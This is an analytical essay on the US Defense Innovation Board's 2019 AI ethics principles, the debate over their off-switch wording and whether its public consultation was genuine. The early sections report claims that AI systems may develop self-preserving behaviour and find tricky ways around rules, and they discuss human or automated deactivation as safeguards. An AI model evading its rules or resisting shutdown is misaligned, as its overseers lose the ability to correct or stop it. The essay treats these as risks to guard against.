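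The board's first version, which appears in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* and in GovCIO Media's report, was vaguer. AI systems were to be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the wording did not specify whether a person or a machine would shut the systems down. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took it to suggest that military AI should diagnose its own faults and shut down whatever was causing them, which would have required more awareness than AI then had.

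Danny Hillis, a computer theorist and co-founder of Applied Invention, wanted the text to mention humans. He joined by phone, and according to the minutes, technical difficulties made the discussion challenging. The minutes list Hillis, McQuade, Schmidt, Richard Murray, Milo Medin, Daniela Rus and Jen Pahlka as the main participants in a debate about the "off switch question", but do not record who took which side.

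Hillis's reason, according to press reports, was that AI systems can develop behaviour that their designers find very hard to predict, some of it "kind of self-preserving". CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* quotes Hillis as having tried to govern such systems and found them discovering "very tricky ways around the rules". Medin told reporters afterwards that the original text had already allowed a human to turn a system off, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Klare adds that some members thought the first version left too much to chance.

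The published text calls for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". According to the minutes, the principles passed with all in favour. Twelve voting members attended, five by phone, and Defense Daily reports that they approved the report by voice vote.

The new wording mentions humans but does not require a human to control the off-switch, so an automatic one would satisfy it. McQuade confirmed to reporters that the text was neutral about whether a person, a simple automated system or another AI should control the switch. Medin said an automatic version might be conventional software with fixed rules that supervises the AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible.

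A separate device of this kind is a good defence against an AI that finds ways around its instructions, provided the AI cannot alter the device. But engineers must decide beforehand what the device should prevent, and Hillis was worried about behaviour that designers fail to predict. A person watching the system might notice such behaviour, though perhaps too late if events moved quickly. The two kinds of switch cover different failures, so requiring both would have offered more protection than allowing either.

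Neither version gave the Arms Control Association what it had asked for, because the principle applies only when a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. If designers build a drone to keep attacking a chosen kind of target after it loses its radio link, a drone that does so is working as intended, and the principle does not require it to stop. The association's rule would have required it to disarm or return home.

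The board had considered a stricter standard. In another footnote in the supporting document, it wrote that it was worth discussing whether the department should build AI systems that it can disable completely. But the department already had non-AI weapons that it could not turn off or recall after a certain point, and the board thought a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It also conceded that concerns about AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable", and presented the final wording as a response to both considerations.

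The comparison with older weapons works for an artillery shell, which nobody can recall but which cannot select a new target. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for targets over several hours, because the situation may change after launch while the weapon is still selecting targets. The department's own law of war manual, quoted in the same supporting document, reflects this difference. It says that people who use more sophisticated autonomous weapons may have a greater duty to take precautions, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon automatically after a certain time. The board could have firmly required such a mechanism for these weapons without requiring it for every AI system.

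### Adoption in 2020

Mark Esper, who had succeeded James Mattis as Secretary of Defense, approved the principles in February 2020. Inside Defense reports that the department made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for carrying them out. At the time, the department was also asking Congress for more AI funding, with priority for "warfighting operations".

The department kept the five headings but rewrote the text beneath them. Its version of "governable" requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The department dropped the phrase "human or automated" and the reference to escalation. The word Hillis had argued for therefore lasted less than four months. In practice the change may have mattered little, because the board's text had already allowed a purely automatic switch. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles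 for using AI in war* quotes Shanahan's similarly general explanation of the adopted principle, that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system behaving in unintended ways.

The board continued to work on one of the problems it had identified, how to test and verify AI. McQuade announced a forthcoming project on the subject at the board's meeting in Austin, Texas, on 5 March 2020, according to the minutes.

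It is less certain whether the principles and the board still have the standing they had in 2020. The department's website, now under the name Department of War, still carries a Department of Defense (2019) news story about the board's unanimous vote, but that story is a record of what the board recommended, not evidence that the principles are current policy.

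## Was it a model of open consultation or a search for legitimacy?

It was some of both. The board let almost anyone address it and invited known critics to its closed discussions. But it assumed that the military would use AI, and it seldom explained why it rejected a request. It was also open about hoping to win trust, which is compatible with listening sincerely.

### The case for a model consultation

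The Defense Innovation Board had some grounds for calling its study "robust, inclusive, and transparent" in its final report. It heard from the public before it drafted any principles, so people could raise whatever they thought important. It then published transcripts and written comments, including demands that the Defense Department was unlikely to accept.

Richard Murray, a board member, told reporters after the Stanford session that the board wanted to lead on the responsible use of military AI. According to VentureBeat, he said the way to do so was to talk to people "who are hoping to help give you some direction".

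The technology specialist Lydia Kostopoulos gave the warmest praise. In a comment published by the Defense Innovation Board, she thanked it for its "transparent inclusiveness". She called the exercise "co-creation" between civilians and senior military advisers, and hoped other countries would consult their own citizens. The board also interviewed Kostopoulos, so she had better access to it than most people who sent comments. She wrote before the board released its principles, so she could not judge what it did with the public's responses.

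Members of the public offered ideas at the start but did not help write the text, so "co-creation" overstates their role. In April 2019, VentureBeat reported that the board would release a draft in July, but the board's later account of its process mentions no public comment on a draft.

There was some real exchange, though, because publishing what people said allowed others to build on it. Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, who had followed an earlier board meeting, criticised the lack of Hispanic and Black members on the board. Quarterman also took up another woman's warning about using AI to "sort" criminals, or students likely to drop out of school, and asked whom such a system would harm when it made mistakes.

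David Danks, the philosopher who co-hosted the board at Carnegie Mellon, supported the exercise for a different reason. He told Maderer that military AI should further the values of the general population, rather than those of a contractor or one group within the military. This is a good argument for asking citizens, but Danks made it on the day of the university's public session to explain why Carnegie Mellon should be involved. He did not assess how well the board was consulting.

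Heather Roff, who helped write the principles, has described the process several times since. At a January 2022 event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), she called it "stakeholder engagement" and said it involved a lot of work with people in the Pentagon and with allies, as well as roundtables and public commentary. In the Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning* (2024), she said hundreds of people had taken part. The board reported more than 100 experts inside and outside government, but Roff may also have been counting officials and members of the public.

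Roff knows the process better than almost anyone, but she is also defending her own work. Her accounts focus on experts, officials and allies, and mention the public only in passing. *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Push*, a later commentary on a military news site, similarly emphasizes the more than a year that the board spent talking to commanders, engineers, policymakers and allies, and adds that the board also drew on civilians' views.

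### Did other countries follow the example?

Allies adopted similar principles, but there is no clear sign that an allied military or parliament copied the listening sessions.

Michael Gibson, deputy head of the British defence ministry's AI and autonomy unit, spoke at the same Brookings event as Roff. He said Britain had spent 18 months preparing its own approach and had consulted the armed forces, academics, ethicists, technologists, civil society and industry. He expected "very significant alignment" with the American and NATO principles. He also said Britain had been learning from its partners and that its defence ministry needed to keep the public's "license to operate". But he did not credit the American consultation as a model, and the people he listed were mostly specialists and organised groups.

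Michael Street, who led data science at NATO's communications agency, described how NATO had written its AI strategy. Policy staff at headquarters developed it, while his agency advised them on what was technically possible. He did not mention a public consultation.

Roff said at the event that the "norm cascade" she had hoped for, in which one country after another adopts similar rules, was now happening. If the American study influenced allies, the department's working group is a more likely route than the public sessions, because officials from partner countries sat on it and could take ideas home. Kostopoulos had hoped that other governments would follow the American example by inviting citizens to take part, but that does not seem to have happened.

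### The case that the department wanted legitimacy

On the less favourable reading, the department needed the help of engineers who distrusted it, so it asked a board with close ties to the technology industry to produce reassuring principles. The public meetings then made those principles seem widely supported, although the public had no power over the text.

While the consultation was still under way, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association wrote in *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* that the Defense Department was pursuing principles in the hope of encouraging AI experts to support military programmes. Senior officials planned to enlist top software engineers to design AI-enhanced weapons.

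Klare's argument is about why the department wanted principles. He wrote only that the board had begun gathering a range of views in public and in private when he mentioned the meetings. His account is good evidence that the department had a self-interested motive, but it does not suggest that the board ignored what it heard.

C4ISRNET likewise described the Stanford session as part of the Pentagon's effort to justify military AI to "a sometimes-hostile technology sector and an ambivalent-at-best public". The department's lawyer spoke first and so could set the terms of the discussion, but speakers challenged him almost immediately, and the board published their objections. If the board had wanted only to reassure people, it could have held an event that was easier to control.

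Rodrigo Ochigame made the broadest attack in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), which appeared seven weeks after the board's vote. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. The article argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict what they could sell. It describes three options for a controversial technology:

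- voluntary principles with no legal force;
- moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias;
- laws that sharply restrict the technology or ban it.

Companies could live with voluntary principles or technical adjustments, Ochigame argued, and talk of ethics kept attention away from bans.

Ochigame thought the Pentagon's version did the same. The board called the department "a deeply ethical organization" and offered to extend its existing ethics to AI. In Ochigame's view, this closed off possibilities such as prohibiting drones for targeted killing. Ochigame also pointed to the board's commercial ties. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and its recommendations appeared less than a week after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a $10 billion cloud-computing contract.

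The article says very little about the consultation, mentioning that MIT gave input on the principles but not discussing the public sessions. The board's list of roundtable participants includes Ito. The article's most damaging inside evidence is about a different body, the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded. Ito complained privately that the Partnership watered down what his group tried to say. Ochigame offered no comparable evidence from inside the board's study.

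The board also has a partial defence on targeted killing. A pilot can kill a chosen person with a drone that contains no AI, so a board asked for AI principles was not the obvious body to decide whether the United States should carry out such killings. This defence does not cover autonomous weapons, which were within the board's subject. The commercial ties matter too, even though the timing of Microsoft's contract proves nothing about the principles. Campaigners with no products to sell could speak, but executives whose companies might sell AI to the department helped decide which of the campaigners' requests to accept.

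Lucy Suchman, the sociologist who had spoken at Stanford, returned to the subject in an April 2021 interview, *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021). She mainly criticised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Eric Schmidt also chaired. She said its final report had placed the most fundamental issues "outside the frame of the discussion". In her view, the report's assumptions that military dominance made the United States safer and that this dominance depended on AI hid other possibilities, such as agreements to reduce competition with China.

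Suchman had followed the Defense Innovation Board since its founding in 2016, and saw it and the commission as the work of one coalition of Silicon Valley and military enthusiasts. But she recalled making her argument about precise weapons and mistaken targets at one of the board's public meetings.

Her criticism of the commission fits the board in part. She said that such bodies treat every weakness in AI as a reason to spend more on it, never as a reason to hesitate. Several of the board's recommendations do ask for more research, including work on AI safety and on making AI results reproducible. The board could reply that many of its critics had wanted better testing, and that it had asked for "greater precaution and scrutiny" of riskier uses. It had also proposed research into mutually beneficial commitments between nations. Even so, the board gave much more attention to making AI work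 properly than to when the military should not use it.

### Who could take part?

Almost anyone could formally comment, in person or in writing. Toby Walsh, for example, wrote from Australia. The main barriers were practical, since the board held only two public sessions, both on weekday afternoons.

Most participants already worked on the subject, as is normal when people choose whether to attend. The board could therefore learn from the sessions which arguments existed, but not how many Americans agreed with them. C4ISRNET noted that there was little polling on autonomous weapons, and that the existing polls suggested Americans were more in favour of developing them if other countries were doing so. The board would have learned more about public opinion from a survey or a panel of randomly chosen citizens.

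In the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the recommendations as the product of 15 months of outreach to industry, government, academia "and the American public". That description was too generous. The critics are right to worry about legitimacy here, because the department was using a small and specialised group to suggest much wider involvement.

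The people whom American military AI was most likely to harm also had little chance to take part in the consultation. Foreign civilians could in principle have written to the board, but it held no session outside the United States. None of the job titles on its list of roundtable participants points to a group representing people who lived under drone strikes.

### Was doing without AI weapons open for discussion?

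Some speakers asked the military to give up autonomous weapons. The board started from a different position, writing in its final report that the department had a duty to preserve its "strategic and technological advantage" over rivals. In its supporting document, the board added that it had not designed the principles to gloss over contentious issues or "to restrict the Department's capabilities".

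Roff's recollections suggest that the department had already decided to use AI. In WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), she said there had been a consensus inside the department that it wanted to use these tools, but with "the right grounding". The consultation could influence that grounding much more easily than it could change the decision.

The board did leave room to reject a particular system. It wrote that the department should not use a system if deploying it to its full extent might lead to unintended harm. It also reprinted questions the United States had proposed in Geneva for judging new weapons technology, including whether military necessity justified developing it. An engineer could use these passages to argue against fielding an unreliable drone, but they would be much less useful to a campaigner who thought it wrong for a machine to choose whom to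 kill, however reliably.

The board could have set out the arguments for and against banning a class of weapons and left the choice to the Secretary of Defense. It was an independent adviser, and the department was free to reject its advice. The board may have felt, however, that the department had asked it how to use AI ethically, and that officials would have stopped listening if it had proposed a ban.

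### Did the board explain what it rejected?

It did so only occasionally. In the Federal Register (2019), the board said that an official would compile written comments and give them to members "for consideration", but it did not promise replies. US agencies that write binding regulations normally have to respond to significant comments, but advisory committees do not.

The board explained much of its wording, and a reader can sometimes work out from this why it did not do what a commenter asked. But it gave no reason for leaving out the central inventory of military AI systems, and it did not answer the arguments for a ban.

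The public comments at the final meeting, which members could not answer, did not fill this gap. The Defense Innovation Board's minutes list 20 commenters, but only about four addressed AI ethics. Others asked about China, software or government contracts. Aaron Barruga relayed a complaint that the department's public innovation hubs were mere "innovation theater". The complaint concerned the department's dealings with start-ups, but it resembled the suspicion about the ethics study.

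The board could have explained its decisions better by listing the main requests in a table, with a sentence or two on why it accepted or rejected each. This would have added only a few pages to a supporting document of about 80 pages and let commenters see whether the board had understood them.

### Did the closed meetings include critics?

The board gave its critics Klare, Suchman and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a larger part in the consultation than five minutes each at a microphone. This is the strongest evidence against the charge that the consultation was only for show.

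However, known critics were a small minority of the named participants, and no one's job title identifies them as an organiser of the Google protest that preceded the study. Some participants withheld their names, so the list may be missing other critics.

Without a record of the discussions, outsiders also cannot check how the critics' arguments were received. An engineer whose colleagues opposed military work, or an official with doubts about a programme, could speak more freely without a transcript. But the board could have protected them and still published an unattributed summary of the main disagreements.

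### Trust as an aim of the study

The board was open about wanting better relations. Its supporting document gave four reasons why AI principles were timely, and two concerned trust and cooperation. The board wrote that responsible development could build public confidence in the department's AI "without decreasing the need to innovate and adopt AI where appropriate". It also thought ties with universities and companies had weakened over the previous 30 years and wanted to restore them. When the principles came out, Nextgov reported that they were partly intended to reassure the public that military leaders took its concerns seriously.

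An organisation that wants people's cooperation has a good reason to find out what they object to, though critics could see a consultation held for that purpose as public relations. If engineers refuse to work on unreliable weapons, the department can win the trust of some of them by responding with better testing. The board also had reason to invite critics, because a study that left them out was unlikely to persuade engineers who shared their doubts.

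This motive has limits. It encourages the department to listen more to people whose help it needs, such as engineers, than to foreign civilians, who have nothing it wants. It also encourages the department to favour requests it can meet without giving up a capability. The board accepted more testing and action on bias much more readily than firm limits on weapons, as one would expect if it was listening sincerely but within those limits.

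The trust did not last in every case. By 2026 Dario Amodei, one of the roundtable participants, was running the AI company Anthropic, which supplied the military with its Claude models. WBUR reported that he refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. At the end of February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then agreed to its own contract, so the industry as a whole had not turned away from the department.

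Roff told the programme that people in the Pentagon still discussed responsible AI but were under pressure to move faster. She felt that the department's new AI strategy indirectly treated "equitable" as one of the "woke" principles, although she had meant the term to address unintended bias in a system's results. The dispute with Anthropic was partly about how much human control a weapon needs. On that question, the board had asked only for "appropriate" judgment, while several commenters wanted a firm rule. The dispute does not prove that the 2019 consultation failed, since the department by then had new leaders and far more capable AI.
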